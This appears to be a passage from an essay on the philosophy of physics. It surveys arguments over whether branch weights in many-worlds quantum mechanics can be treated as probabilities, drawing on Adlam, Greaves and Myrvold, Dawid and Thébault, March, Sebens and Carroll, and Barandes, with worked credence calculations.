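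The second objection is that, even if behaviourism is true, we still need to explain why the belief is rational. In a one-world theory, scientists assume that the frequencies they observe are close to the underlying chances. They can justify this with the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. In a long series of independent trials, there is a high chance that the frequency of each result will be close to its chance, so a rational person should be confident that it is. Adlam argues that this justification works only if matching credences to chances is rational *because* it tends to produce true beliefs. If it were rational only because it made for good bets, the scientists' confidence would have nothing to do with whether the frequencies were close to the chances.

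Adlam also answers Papineau's point that one-world theories don't explain why chances should guide us either. A one-world theorist can use "chance" as a placeholder for whatever in the world makes beliefs guided by chances tend to be true, even without knowing what it is. A branch weight can't be a placeholder, because many-worlds already identifies it as a physical feature of the quantum state. Whether it should also guide belief is a further question. Something in a one-world universe could fill the placeholder's role, though this argument doesn't prove that anything does. In many-worlds, every sequence of results occurs, so the weights can't explain why Omar saw his sequence instead of another.

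The argument can take truth into account by replacing money with accuracy, as Greaves and Wallace did in their proof about conditionalization. Adlam replies that people also have practical goals. If a person's actions serve both kinds of goal, we can't infer her credences from her behaviour without knowing how she balances them. Greaves and Wallace avoid this by considering only decisions about what to believe, but practical goals affect those decisions too. There is also no single rational balance. If truth always mattered as much as everything else, it would be irrational to stay at home instead of doing experiments. Choosing a balance is therefore another decision, which needs either a further set of utilities or a kind of reasoning outside decision theory. Adlam suggests that if some reasoning lies outside decision theory, reasoning about what to believe may too.

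This objection is not decisive, because we can ask which credences would be most accurate without asking how much Omar cares about accuracy. A more serious problem is deciding whose accuracy should count. Suppose Omar decides in advance to have credence x in many-worlds if he sees up, and wants to minimise his expected squared error. If the rival is true, he has a 0.5 chance of seeing up, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5x² to his expected error. If many-worlds is true, one successor certainly sees up, and that successor's error contributes 0.5 × w(1 − x)², where w is how much the successor's accuracy counts. The best x is w/(w + 0.5).

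If Omar sets w equal to the branch weight of 0.9, his credence becomes 0.64. If he adds both successors' errors, w is 1 and his credence becomes 0.67. If he averages them equally, w is 0.5 and his credence stays at 0.5, whichever result he sees. The same choice between adding and averaging arose for Beauty's two wakings. Accuracy supports treating branch weights as probabilities only if Omar has already decided to weight his successors by them.

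### Learning the weights from frequencies

In 2010 Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold proposed a method of statistical inference for both branching and non-branching theories. As March explains it, a person has *quasi-credences*, which measure how much each possibility counts in her decisions. Her quasi-credence in an event is p if she supposes either that it has chance p or that it happens on branches with total weight p. She then updates her quasi-credences in the usual way.

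Suppose a machine prepares electrons identically, and the weight of up could be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Omar starts with a quasi-credence of 1/3 in each. If he sees seven ups in ten measurements, his quasi-credence in 0.7 rises to about 0.60. If he sees 70 in 100, it rises above 0.999. The calculation would be the same if the three weights were chances.

The method replaces the belief step for individual results. A quasi-credence of 0.7 in up need not mean that Omar thinks up is likely, since he may be sure that both results will occur. *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics* (Dawid and Thébault, 2014) quotes Greaves and Myrvold's summary that someone with reasonable preferences "will act as if she believes that there are physical branch weights". David Albert complains that, on this account, betting has "nothing whatsoever to do with guessing"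 whether an event will happen.

But according to the same summary, seeing high-weight results raises a person's rational *credence* in a branching theory. Even if the inputs to that calculation are degrees of concern, the output is a degree of belief in a theory of physics, so the method still needs the belief step for theories. Its defenders can take that step if a credence is whatever number represents a person's preferences, which is the account March attributes to them.

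The truth step is harder. Suppose the true weight of up is 0.7 and Omar makes 100 measurements. Every sequence of ups and downs occurs. Branches with between 60 and 80 ups have about 98 percent of the total weight, and Omar's successors on those branches will estimate the weight roughly correctly. But if each measurement produced exactly two branches, about 96 percent of the branches would have between 40 and 60 ups, and most of the successors on them would conclude that the weight was close to 0.5. Defenders can answer that there is no definite number of branches. That rules out counting branches, but it doesn't show that measuring by weight is the right way to judge whether a method usually leads to the truth.

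### A theorem that is either stubborn or redundant

Greaves and Myrvold saw their method as a supplement to the Deutsch-Wallace theorem, but Dawid and Thébault argue that the two conflict. They imagine physicists finding a radioactive isotope whose decays follow a regular statistical pattern that violates the Born rule. Someone who believes many-worlds would then have to choose between the bets the theorem requires and the bets the data support.

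For someone who follows the theorem, no statistics could ever count against many-worlds. The theorem implies that certain bets are rational, but not that the results will agree with them. Dawid and Thébault compare it to a theory that gives a one-in-a-million chance of an afterlife, where people who bet on it beforehand receive a million pounds and people who bet against it receive one pound. Nobody can collect anything if there is no afterlife, so the only rational bet is that there is one. But a man who accepted the theory and then learned that there was no afterlife would have no reason to think the theory false, since he expected none.

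If she follows the data instead, the theorem is redundant, because it gives the right bets only when she would have reached them from the data anyway.

Dawid and Thébault accept that Greaves and Myrvold's method, used without the theorem, would let data refute many-worlds, but they think it would sacrifice too much explanatory power. They compare the result to a theory of gases that leaves out Newton's force law and adds the observed distribution of molecular speeds. If the speeds had been different, a physicist could have changed the added distribution and left the rest of the theory alone. Such a theory would predict successfully but explain almost nothing.

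The comparison with heaven is less damaging than it looks. A one-world theory with chances doesn't rule out any sequence of results either. It makes some sequences improbable, and we count it as refuted when we see one that is improbable enough. So many-worlds isn't at fault merely because the theorem doesn't entail what people will see. The question is whether a low weight gives Omar a reason to be surprised, as a low chance would. The heaven example assumes that it doesn't, because the betting odds in that example have nothing to do with how likely the event is.

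James Read replied in 2018 that someone who saw results contrary to the Born rule would stop believing many-worlds, so the theorem would no longer apply to her. March finds this reply plausible but incomplete. If believing a theory means having credence 1 in it, no evidence can lower her credence under the usual updating rule. Read suggested that belief could mean having a credence above some threshold, such as 0.9. But suppose someone has credence 0.95 in many-worlds, which gives the result "up" a weight of 0.9, and credence 0.05 in the one-world rival, which gives "up" a chance of 0.5. Her overall credence in "up" should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. However, she counts as believing many-worlds on Read's account, so the theorem requires a credence of 0.9.

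March's own reply is that the theorem fixes a *conditional* credence, a rational person's credence in up supposing that many-worlds is true and the electron is in a certain state. Omar's conditional credence is 0.9, but before the measurement his overall credence in up is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the results don't fit the Born rule, his credence in many-worlds falls, so his bets change too. Only someone who gave no credence to any alternative to quantum mechanics would keep betting by the Born rule whatever the results, and March attributes that to the person's starting credences, not to many-worlds.

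March also denies that the theorem is redundant, because Omar needs the 0.9 to test many-worlds. Greaves and Myrvold's method might lead him to a weight of about 0.9 for up, which measures how much he should care about up branches. The equations of quantum mechanics also give those branches a squared coefficient of 0.9, but nothing in the method connects the two numbers. He could notice that they have agreed in every experiment so far, but that wouldn't cover untried kinds of experiment. With the theorem, the agreement follows from many-worlds, so Born-rule frequencies can support the theory.

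This is a good answer to Dawid and Thébault, but it doesn't answer Adlam's objections, because March accepts the defenders' view that credence is whatever represents a rational person's preferences. If that view is wrong, the theorem shows that Omar should *act* as if up had probability 0.9 on the supposition that many-worlds is true, but he still doesn't know how strongly to expect up.

### Starting from uncertainty instead of preference

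Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start with beliefs, so they don't need to infer them from betting behavior. A measuring device splits into branches in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so each successor always exists for a short time before she knows which result is on her branch. Her uncertainty is self-locating, like Sleeping Beauty's about the day, and she can have an ordinary credence about which result it is.

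They propose that when several observers have identical experiences, an observer's credence in being any particular one of them should not depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose Alice makes a measurement with two equally weighted results. One device shows a heart or a diamond, and another shows a club or a spade. In the first set-up, the heart appears on the same branch as the club, and the diamond with the spade. In the second, the club-and-spade device is wired the other way, so the heart appears with the spade and the diamond with the club.

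Rewiring one device shouldn't affect Alice's credence about what the other shows, so the heart is equally likely in both set-ups. The set-ups differ only in how the two devices match up, so by the same reasoning the spade is equally likely in both. The spade is on the diamond's branch in the first set-up and on the heart's branch in the second. The diamond in the first set-up is therefore as likely as the heart in the second, which is as likely as the heart in the first, so the heart and the diamond each have probability 1/2.

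The principle also covers unequal weights. Suppose Alice has measured a particle but hasn't looked at the result, and Bob's device then measures a second particle only if the first was up. This leaves two up branches with a weight of 1/4 each and one down branch with a weight of 1/2. If Alice counted branches, her credence in down would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, though nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. According to Sebens and Carroll, it should stay at 1/2, the weight of the down branch.

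They then apply this reasoning to testing theories. Alice thinks her particle is equally likely to be in a state that gives "up" a weight of 0.9 or in one that gives it 0.1. Before she looks, her credence that she is on an "up" branch is 0.9 given the first state and 0.1 given the second. If she looks and sees "up", her credence in the first state rises to 0.9. Omar could use the same reasoning to reach 0.64 without betting on anything.

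Sebens and Carroll describe their principle as well motivated but not beyond doubt. It makes extra branching elsewhere irrelevant to Alice's beliefs, much as Wallace's axiom of branching indifference makes branching irrelevant to preferences. Someone who thinks the number of copies matters will object that Bob's measurement has created another copy of Alice.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) rejects this principle and every other attempt to single out the right credences in such cases. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially self-locating. Your body could have woken you at a different time, so the answer tells you something about what the world is like. But if someone has made an exact duplicate of you and you wonder which of the two you are, there are no further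 facts about the world to learn, and no process put you in one body instead of the other. This is *pure* self-locating uncertainty, and Adlam argues that reason doesn't require any particular credence about it.

In one argument, someone replaces you with five copies, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feeds them for a year in proportion to their numbers while they are in a coma. When they wake, each bets on her own number before she can notice her size. If the copies want to maximise their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. But if they think a heavier copy's winnings matter more, in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10. Nothing they could observe would show that one bet was better than the other, so their betting odds only express what they care about. With an ordinary die, by contrast, someone who has settled on a goal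 still has to find out how the die tends to land.

Adlam makes the same point about truth. To say that a way of assigning credences usually leads to true beliefs, we first have to decide which observers to count, and that decision already fixes the credences. The symmetries that Sebens and Carroll rely on don't help. In ordinary cases, we are right to rely on a symmetry if it belongs to the process that produces the result. The faces of a weighted die may look alike, but their likeness is a bad guide to how it will land. In many-worlds, a process produces all the branches, but no process puts Alice on one of them.

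If Adlam is right, Omar can put any number from 0 to 1 in place of the 0.9 in his calculation, so his credence in many-worlds after seeing up could be anything from 0 to about 0.67. Adlam concludes that we shouldn't use credences of this kind to test theories.

This view has a consequence outside physics that is hard to accept. Suppose 1,000 observers have exactly your experiences, and one of them is a computer simulation. Most people would be almost certain that they were not the simulation. Adlam thinks reason permits that confidence but doesn't require it, even though you could be certain you weren't simulated if none of the 1,000 were.

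Adlam recommends dividing credence among whole possible worlds first, and only then among the observers within each. This has the awkward result that Omar's credence in many-worlds would rise to 0.67 whether he saw up or down, because either result would rule out only the possibility that the rival theory is true and the other result occurred. In an earlier paper, Adlam argues that when we draw conclusions from evidence, we must set aside hypotheses that put us in such a deviant relation to it. This rule keeps Omar from becoming certain of many-worlds for no reason, but it only concerns which theories to test and gives him no reason to think many-worlds false.

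### "Why be rational in your sense?"

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that a many-worlds theorist can get the Born rule only by postulating it, deducing it or inferring it from past experience, and that all three fail. They object to deductions like Wallace's by imagining someone who tells you to be rational in a specific way. You can reasonably ask why, and an ordinary answer would be that you will probably do better. But a many-worlds theorist can't give that answer before establishing what "probably" means, which the deduction was supposed to do.

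They add that in many-worlds, plenty of people ignore all such advice and do very well. They call these people "Costanza agents", after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. You might be one yourself, and replying that this is unlikely would assume the probabilities in question.

The theorist also can't avoid relying on probabilities by appealing to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In some branches, the bookmaker spontaneously changes his mind and doesn't collect, so the loss isn't guaranteed. A defender could say that branches of tiny weight don't exist as separate worlds. Adlam and Barandes answer that she would then have to justify a threshold of weight below which a branch doesn't count. In other theories, physicists can neglect a small quantity because they can calculate how little it affects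 what they will observe. In many-worlds, they can't say what a small weight means for observation until they know that weights are probabilities.

This objection works well against anyone who relies on the loss itself. It is weaker against Ramsey's and Skyrms's reading of the Dutch book, because the fault in Maya's valuations exists even in branches where nobody exploits it. A defender of Wallace's axioms can also say that not every rule of reason has to be justified by making success more probable. For example, our reason for avoiding contradiction isn't that it usually helps us succeed. But this answer supports only the axioms about consistency, and it is doubtful that indifference to extra branching is one of them.

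Adlam and Barandes argue that we can't infer the Born rule from past experience in many-worlds, because every possible past is followed by every possible future. Even if Omar has seen Born-rule frequencies all his life, some of his successors will see them continue and others will not. In a one-world theory, scientists can't prove that the future will resemble the past either, but it could. In many-worlds, the future can't resemble the past for all of Omar's successors, and saying that it will for most of them again requires a measure of "most".

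The remaining option is to postulate the Born rule, as Baxter does in the 2026 paper with the four aces. If the postulate is part of the theory, the 0.9 in Omar's calculation no longer depends on anyone's preferences, and Born-rule frequencies support the theory and postulate together. Dawid and Thébault's complaint that someone could adjust the weights to fit any data has less force, because the postulate fixes the weights before the experiment.

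Adlam and Barandes object that the postulate has nothing to describe. The basic laws of many-worlds mention only the quantum state, and branches and observers emerge from it, as tables emerge from chemistry. A chemist can't add a law that all tables are yellow, because the chemistry already determines their colour. The comparison is not quite fair to Baxter, because the quantum state doesn't determine how likely an observer is to end up with a certain record. If it did, there would be no problem of probability to solve. The postulate therefore adds something the laws leave open, without contradicting them.

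They also consider a postulate that simply tells us what to believe, and object that two scientists could lay down conflicting postulates with no way to test either. This is a better objection. Baxter's postulate avoids this objection only if there is a fact about which record Omar will have, and on Greaves's view there is no such fact before Omar branches.

March allows that many-worlds with the Born rule added would be a coherent theory, but many of its defenders don't want to add anything. Wallace has argued that one advantage of many-worlds over its rivals is that it needs no mathematics beyond the equations physicists already use. This also makes it easier to apply to quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. Adlam and Barandes reply that a bare postulate would not explain the observed statistics, and that if it were the best explanation available, physicists should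 look for a better one instead of believing it. But the textbook account also postulates its probabilities without explaining them, so the objection applies to it too.
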